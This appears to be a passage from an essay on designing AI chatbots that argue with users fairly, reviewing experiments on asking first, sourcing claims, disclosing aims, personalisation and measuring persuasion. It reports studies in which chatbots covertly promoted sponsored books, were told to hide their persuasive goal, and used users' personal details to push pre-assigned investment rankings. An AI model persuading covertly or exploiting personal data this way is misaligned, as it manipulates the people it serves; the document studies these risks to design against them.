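Even when an AI is right to argue with a user, it can argue unfairly, for instance by overwhelming her with statistics or hiding who told it to take a side. Developers can guard against this with fairly simple design measures, several of which researchers have tested with mixed results.

### Asking before arguing

A chatbot can begin by asking the user why she believes what she does, as DebunkBot's designers did, so that it can respond to her own reasons. Asking also gives her a chance to mention something the chatbot doesn't know.

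*Just the facts* can't show how much asking people for their reasons contributes, because the researchers asked everyone, whichever version of the conversation followed. It does suggest that one good question and one good answer may produce most of the effect of a long exchange. In its second experiment, with 903 believers, a full conversation with GPT-5.2 lowered belief by 14.6 points, a single message that answered the person's reasons lowered it by 11.8, and an unrelated chat lowered it by 1.4.

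Asking permission before arguing addresses Tsai's complaint about pressing reasons on people who don't want them. The chatbot might say, "I think that's mistaken. Would you like to hear why?" This is better than "May I share some thoughts?", because a user who says no still learns that the chatbot disagrees. But some of the people who most need the argument will turn it down.

### Fewer claims, with sources

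In the British experiments, people couldn't tell when a persuader was getting things wrong, so a chatbot should make its claims easy to check. A link is not enough if the page is long, or if it doesn't support the claim, as the broadcasters often found with AI news answers. The chatbot should link to a source for the claim its argument most depends on, and say where on the page to look.

In the first experiment in *Just the facts*, however, the AI made an average of 26 claims per conversation, which is more than most users are likely to check. The paper also tested a version in which the AI had to keep its replies as short as possible. This halved the number of words and cut the claims to about 18. The table shows how far belief fell in this and other versions.

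| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief, in points |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| The AI keeps its replies short | 13.8 |
| The AI aims to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Participants know that the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Participants think of the exchange as a debate | 11.9 |
| The AI persuades without evidence or reasoned argument | 3.8 |

Only the version without evidence differed reliably from the standard one. But the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least about 6 or 7 points, more than half the standard effect, so some of the other changes may have made a modest difference.

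Claim density was the best predictor of persuasion in the British experiments, so a developer might fear that limiting claims would make a chatbot useless against false beliefs. The result for short replies is reassuring on this point. Limiting claims also reduces errors. If each claim has a 95% chance of being true and errors are independent, the chance that a conversation contains no errors is 26% with 26 claims, 40% with 18, and 86% with three.

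In the experiments on the Trump and Kirk shootings, DebunkBot beat a fact sheet, but it also answered each person individually, which left unclear how much the attempt to persuade mattered. The version that aimed to inform helps answer this. An AI instructed to inform people seems to do about as well as one instructed to persuade them, provided that it answers their reasons. The informing version still offered counterarguments, which a strict no-persuasion rule would not allow. But a developer can probably drop the instruction to "very effectively persuade" without losing much effectiveness.

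### Saying what the AI is trying to do

Disclosure is the measure that regulators like best, and the evidence for its simplest forms is weak. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 American e-book readers choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500, which they expected to receive. The researchers secretly picked a fifth of the books at random as "sponsored". Some participants used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top. The others talked to one of five leading AI models, under instructions that varied:

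| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Correctly identified the promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot persuades people to choose them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot persuades, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot persuades and hides that it is doing so | 40.7% | 9.5% |

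The last column shows the average share of the books each person named as promoted that had actually been promoted. People who noticed no bias were scored as zero. Most people did badly even when there were labels on the screen.

The warning and labels cut the rate of choosing sponsored books by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. The study could have missed a real effect, because the researchers planned it to detect differences of about 10 points. They also ran the labelled version a few weeks after the unlabelled one, with different people. Given the margins of error, the true reduction could be anywhere from zero to about 12 points. Even a 12-point reduction would have left people choosing sponsored books at more than twice the rate expected by chance.

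Participants may not have minded much, since they were getting a book they had chosen. They could swap it for a dollar, and those the chatbot had persuaded kept their book about as often as the rest. After the researchers explained the experiment, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in all three persuasion conditions, including the one with labels. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the word "Sponsored" without connecting it to what the chatbot was saying.

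Showing people a chatbot's instructions reduced its influence much more than labelling its content as AI-generated did in a study by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*. In the study, 1,500 British adults discussed a policy with a chatbot that argued for it on behalf of a campaign. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 with no disclosure, and by 13.1 with a prominent label saying the content was AI-generated. A third group saw the same label and the chatbot's instructions, which included which side to take, how to argue, and to keep its goal hidden, and their support rose by only 6.3 points.

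The AI label probably failed because at least 98% of the people in every group, labelled or not, already knew they were talking to an AI. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers to make sure that people know this, but this evidence suggests the requirement will do little to make chatbots less persuasive. People who saw the instructions argued back more, found the conversation more manipulative and wanted stiffer penalties for the campaign.

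It is unclear which part of the disclosure had this effect. Learning that a chatbot has been instructed to hide its goal would make most people wary, and an honest chatbot would have no such instructions to disclose. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also chose policies on which AI had already proved persuasive. They warn that people may get used to such notices.

In the debunking experiment, belief fell by 9.1 points instead of 10.9 among people who knew that the AI would try to change their minds. The AI kept about five-sixths of its effect, while the campaign's chatbot kept half. The comparison is loose, because the debunking participants never saw the AI's instructions and the true reduction in the effect could have been as large as 6 points. Still, the result is what Breakey's sunlight test would lead us to expect, since disclosure should weaken persuasion least when the argument is good and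 the persuader has nothing to hide.

A business can also lie about its chatbot's purpose. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore want disclosures of purpose to be binding and open to audit.

### Letting users switch off personalisation

A user can know what a chatbot is arguing for without knowing why it chose those arguments for her. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) asked 240 Americans with stock market experience to rank three unnamed drug companies as investments. GPT-5.4 then argued for a ranking, and the participants ranked the companies again. The researchers had assigned the AI's ranking in advance, rotating through all six possible orders, so it didn't depend on the companies' merits or on the participant.

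For half of the participants, the AI tied its arguments to their lives, using facts such as their age, job, income and values. It also matched its style to the personality of half of the participants, who were chosen separately. Matching the style made no reliable difference. Of the people who got arguments tied to their lives, 59.2% changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% of those who didn't. People who got these arguments also moved further towards the AI's ranking.

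Their opinion of the AI barely reflected this. People who got the personal arguments felt more influenced (5.2 versus 4.5 on a seven-point scale), but they didn't rate the AI as noticeably more trustworthy, intelligent or correct. Those who had disagreed with it most at the start moved furthest towards its ranking, even though they were less inclined to think the ranking was right. A developer who tracked only users' trust ratings would have missed the change in their decisions.

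Some of these personal facts were relevant, since a person close to retirement has good reason to avoid risk. But the AI would have used her age to support whichever ranking it had drawn. The effect was also limited. Personal arguments changed how people ranked the companies but not how likely they said they were to invest in each, and tailoring never added more than a point in the British political experiments.

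Rahman and colleagues recommend showing users how an AI uses their personal information and letting them control it. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) describes a prototype that displays the model's internal picture of the user and lets her change it. The paper also reports a user study of reactions to the design. Seeing the picture may not protect her much, because the investors already noticed that the AI was tailoring its advice. A switch that turns off the use of her profile could be more useful, since she could compare the chatbot's argument with the one it would give anybody else. The chatbot should still respond to reasons she gives in the conversation, because she offers them to get a reply.

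### The other side's case, and the user's refusal

In the shopping experiment, people were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot added caveats to the other books or described them flatly. This is only a correlation, but it shows how a system can mislead users without saying anything false about the product it is selling. Labeling the sponsored books does not correct what the chatbot leaves out about the others.

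To argue fairly, an AI should state the strongest case against its own conclusion, the one a well-informed opponent would choose, while avoiding false balance. A token concession isn't enough. In the investment study, the AI always admitted a strength of the lower-ranked company before defending its own choice, and 47% of people still changed their ranking. The researchers had included these admissions as a persuasive technique. Because everyone heard them, we can't tell from the study whether people would have moved more or less without them.

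The same AI regularly reminded people that the decision was theirs, and it never asked them to change their ranking. But a chatbot can repeat such reminders while it keeps pushing, so stopping is a better way to respect a refusal. If the user says she has heard enough, the chatbot should drop the subject unless she raises it again, important new evidence appears or somebody is in danger. Stopping probably makes it only slightly less persuasive, given how effective a single message was against conspiracy theories.

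### Questions instead of conclusions

Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, wants a more thorough change, in which AI would behave like a good philosophy tutor, who makes sure that a student has faced the important questions but doesn't try to convert her. Koralus fears that as people rely on AI for more decisions, whoever controls it will "nudge" them, steering their choices through how it presents the options, without taking any away. Even well-meant nudges could leave people less able to learn from experience and adapt when circumstances change.

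The argument depends on what makes a change of mind your own. Suppose you think that knowledge is justified true belief. Someone asks whether you know that it is noon if your watch says noon and is right, but only because it happens to have stopped at that time. Most people decide that you don't, and give up the definition. Their new view is their own, even though someone else asked the question, because they reached it by their own judgment. According to Koralus, people aim for "erotetic equilibrium" (*erotetic* means to do with questions), a state in which their views would survive any relevant questions they might consider. An AI preserves their autonomy if its questions help them towards that state.

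Koralus admits that a sophist can ask questions too, so the AI has to be seeking the truth itself. Its users should also own and control it, keep their conversations private, and choose the communities whose questions it draws on. That would help prevent a few companies from controlling the arguments. But Koralus accepts that the AI's opinion still guides which questions come up, so this design needs disclosure as much as an openly persuasive one does.

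Experiments on questioning adults have had opposite results, though none tested the whole of Koralus's design. Questioning beat explaining in the fencing problems used by Asher and colleagues, but it took 13.3 minutes, compared with about seven for the alternatives. Even so, people who were questioned rated the session as less burdensome than people who read explanations did, especially if they had started with weaker skills.

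Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *It Matters How You Say It*, had 98 adults judge whether 40 claims were true, with advice available in eight styles. Stating the key fact or explaining it step by step made people more accurate, but asking Socratic questions didn't. People also took 18 seconds longer per claim with Socratic questions than when the advice stated the fact. Several participants disliked the styles that asked questions, and one wanted an answer with "no questions after". The study was exploratory. The researchers wrote the advice by hand, used only five claims for each style, and gave people a single question with no follow-up.

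One of their examples suggests why questioning failed. The claim was that Phil Knight founded the sportswear company ASICS, and the advice was "How are Nike and ASICS connected?" Someone who doesn't know that Knight co-founded Nike learns nothing from that question. The people with the fencing problems, by contrast, already had the information they needed, and the tutor kept asking questions until they worked out the answer. A user who thinks a vaccine causes a disease is like the person asked about ASICS, because questions won't tell her how often unvaccinated children get the disease. The chatbot should give her the figures and then ask what she makes of them.

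### A reply to the vaccine user

Suppose the chatbot has asked her why she suspects the vaccine, and she has said that her nephew fell ill two weeks after his injection. She has also agreed to hear the case against. With invented figures, the reply might be:

> I don't think the vaccine causes this disease, and I'm going to try to persuade you of that. You can tell me to stop at any time. I can see why the timing worries you. But if the vaccine were to blame, vaccinated children would get the disease more often, and they don't. A study followed 600,000 children for a year, and about 5 in every 10,000 fell ill, whether or not they'd been vaccinated. Since 500,000 of them had been vaccinated, about ten would have fallen ill within two weeks of the injection by coincidence. The best argument on your side is that even a study this large could miss a risk to a very small group of children, and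 I can't completely rule that out. The vaccine can also cause a serious allergic reaction, in about one child in a million, but that's a different illness. Here's a link to the study. The table on page 3 compares the two groups. Is there anything about your nephew's illness that this doesn't explain?

The reply relies on evidence, makes few claims and admits its aim. *Just the facts* reports that an AI could do all of this and still change minds. The reply addresses the reason the user gave and uses no other information about her. It mentions the allergic reaction because Breakey objects to withholding evidence. If she answers that she would rather not continue, the chatbot should drop the subject.

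### Testing a persuasive assistant

Users' ratings are a bad way to find out whether these methods work. The investors' trust in the AI hardly changed when its influence grew. In the study by Sabouri and colleagues, the style of advice that people liked best surrounded the key fact with distractions and didn't reliably improve their accuracy.

To measure accuracy, a developer could ask people how confident they are in a mix of true and false claims, have them discuss some of the claims with the assistant, and compare their Brier scores before and after. The test should include claims the assistant gets wrong, with separate results for those, and should pass the symmetry test. A comparison group should get the same facts without the argument.

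Calibration needs its own check, because people can become surer without becoming more accurate. In the fact-checking study, confidence rose after every style of advice, including the questions that didn't help. Suppose someone is right 56% of the time, roughly the participants' rate before any advice. If she is 60% confident in each answer, her average Brier score is 0.56 × 0.4² + 0.44 × 0.6², or about 0.25. If a conversation raises her confidence to 90% but not her accuracy, her score worsens to 0.36.

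The test should also let people say they don't know. According to *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people with access to AI advice are less willing to admit ignorance, even when the advice is wrong and they have an incentive to be accurate. A test that forces everyone to choose an answer would hide this reluctance.

Next, the developer could ask users to write the best case for each side, and have graders mark the answers without knowing which version of the assistant each user talked to. A user who can repeat only the winning arguments has changed her mind without learning much about the dispute. In the spirit of Koralus, the developer could also ask her a good question that the assistant never raised, and see whether she can answer it or sensibly change her view.

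Finally, the developer should test people again after a few months, and on claims they never discussed with the assistant. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that conversations with AI weaken false beliefs but build no lasting skill at telling what is true, so an assistant could correct the same people for years without making them better at judging claims on their own. If the assistant persuades people of something false, the belief does more harm the longer it lasts. The developer should therefore count how many people are closer to the truth months later, including those who no longer agree with the assistant.
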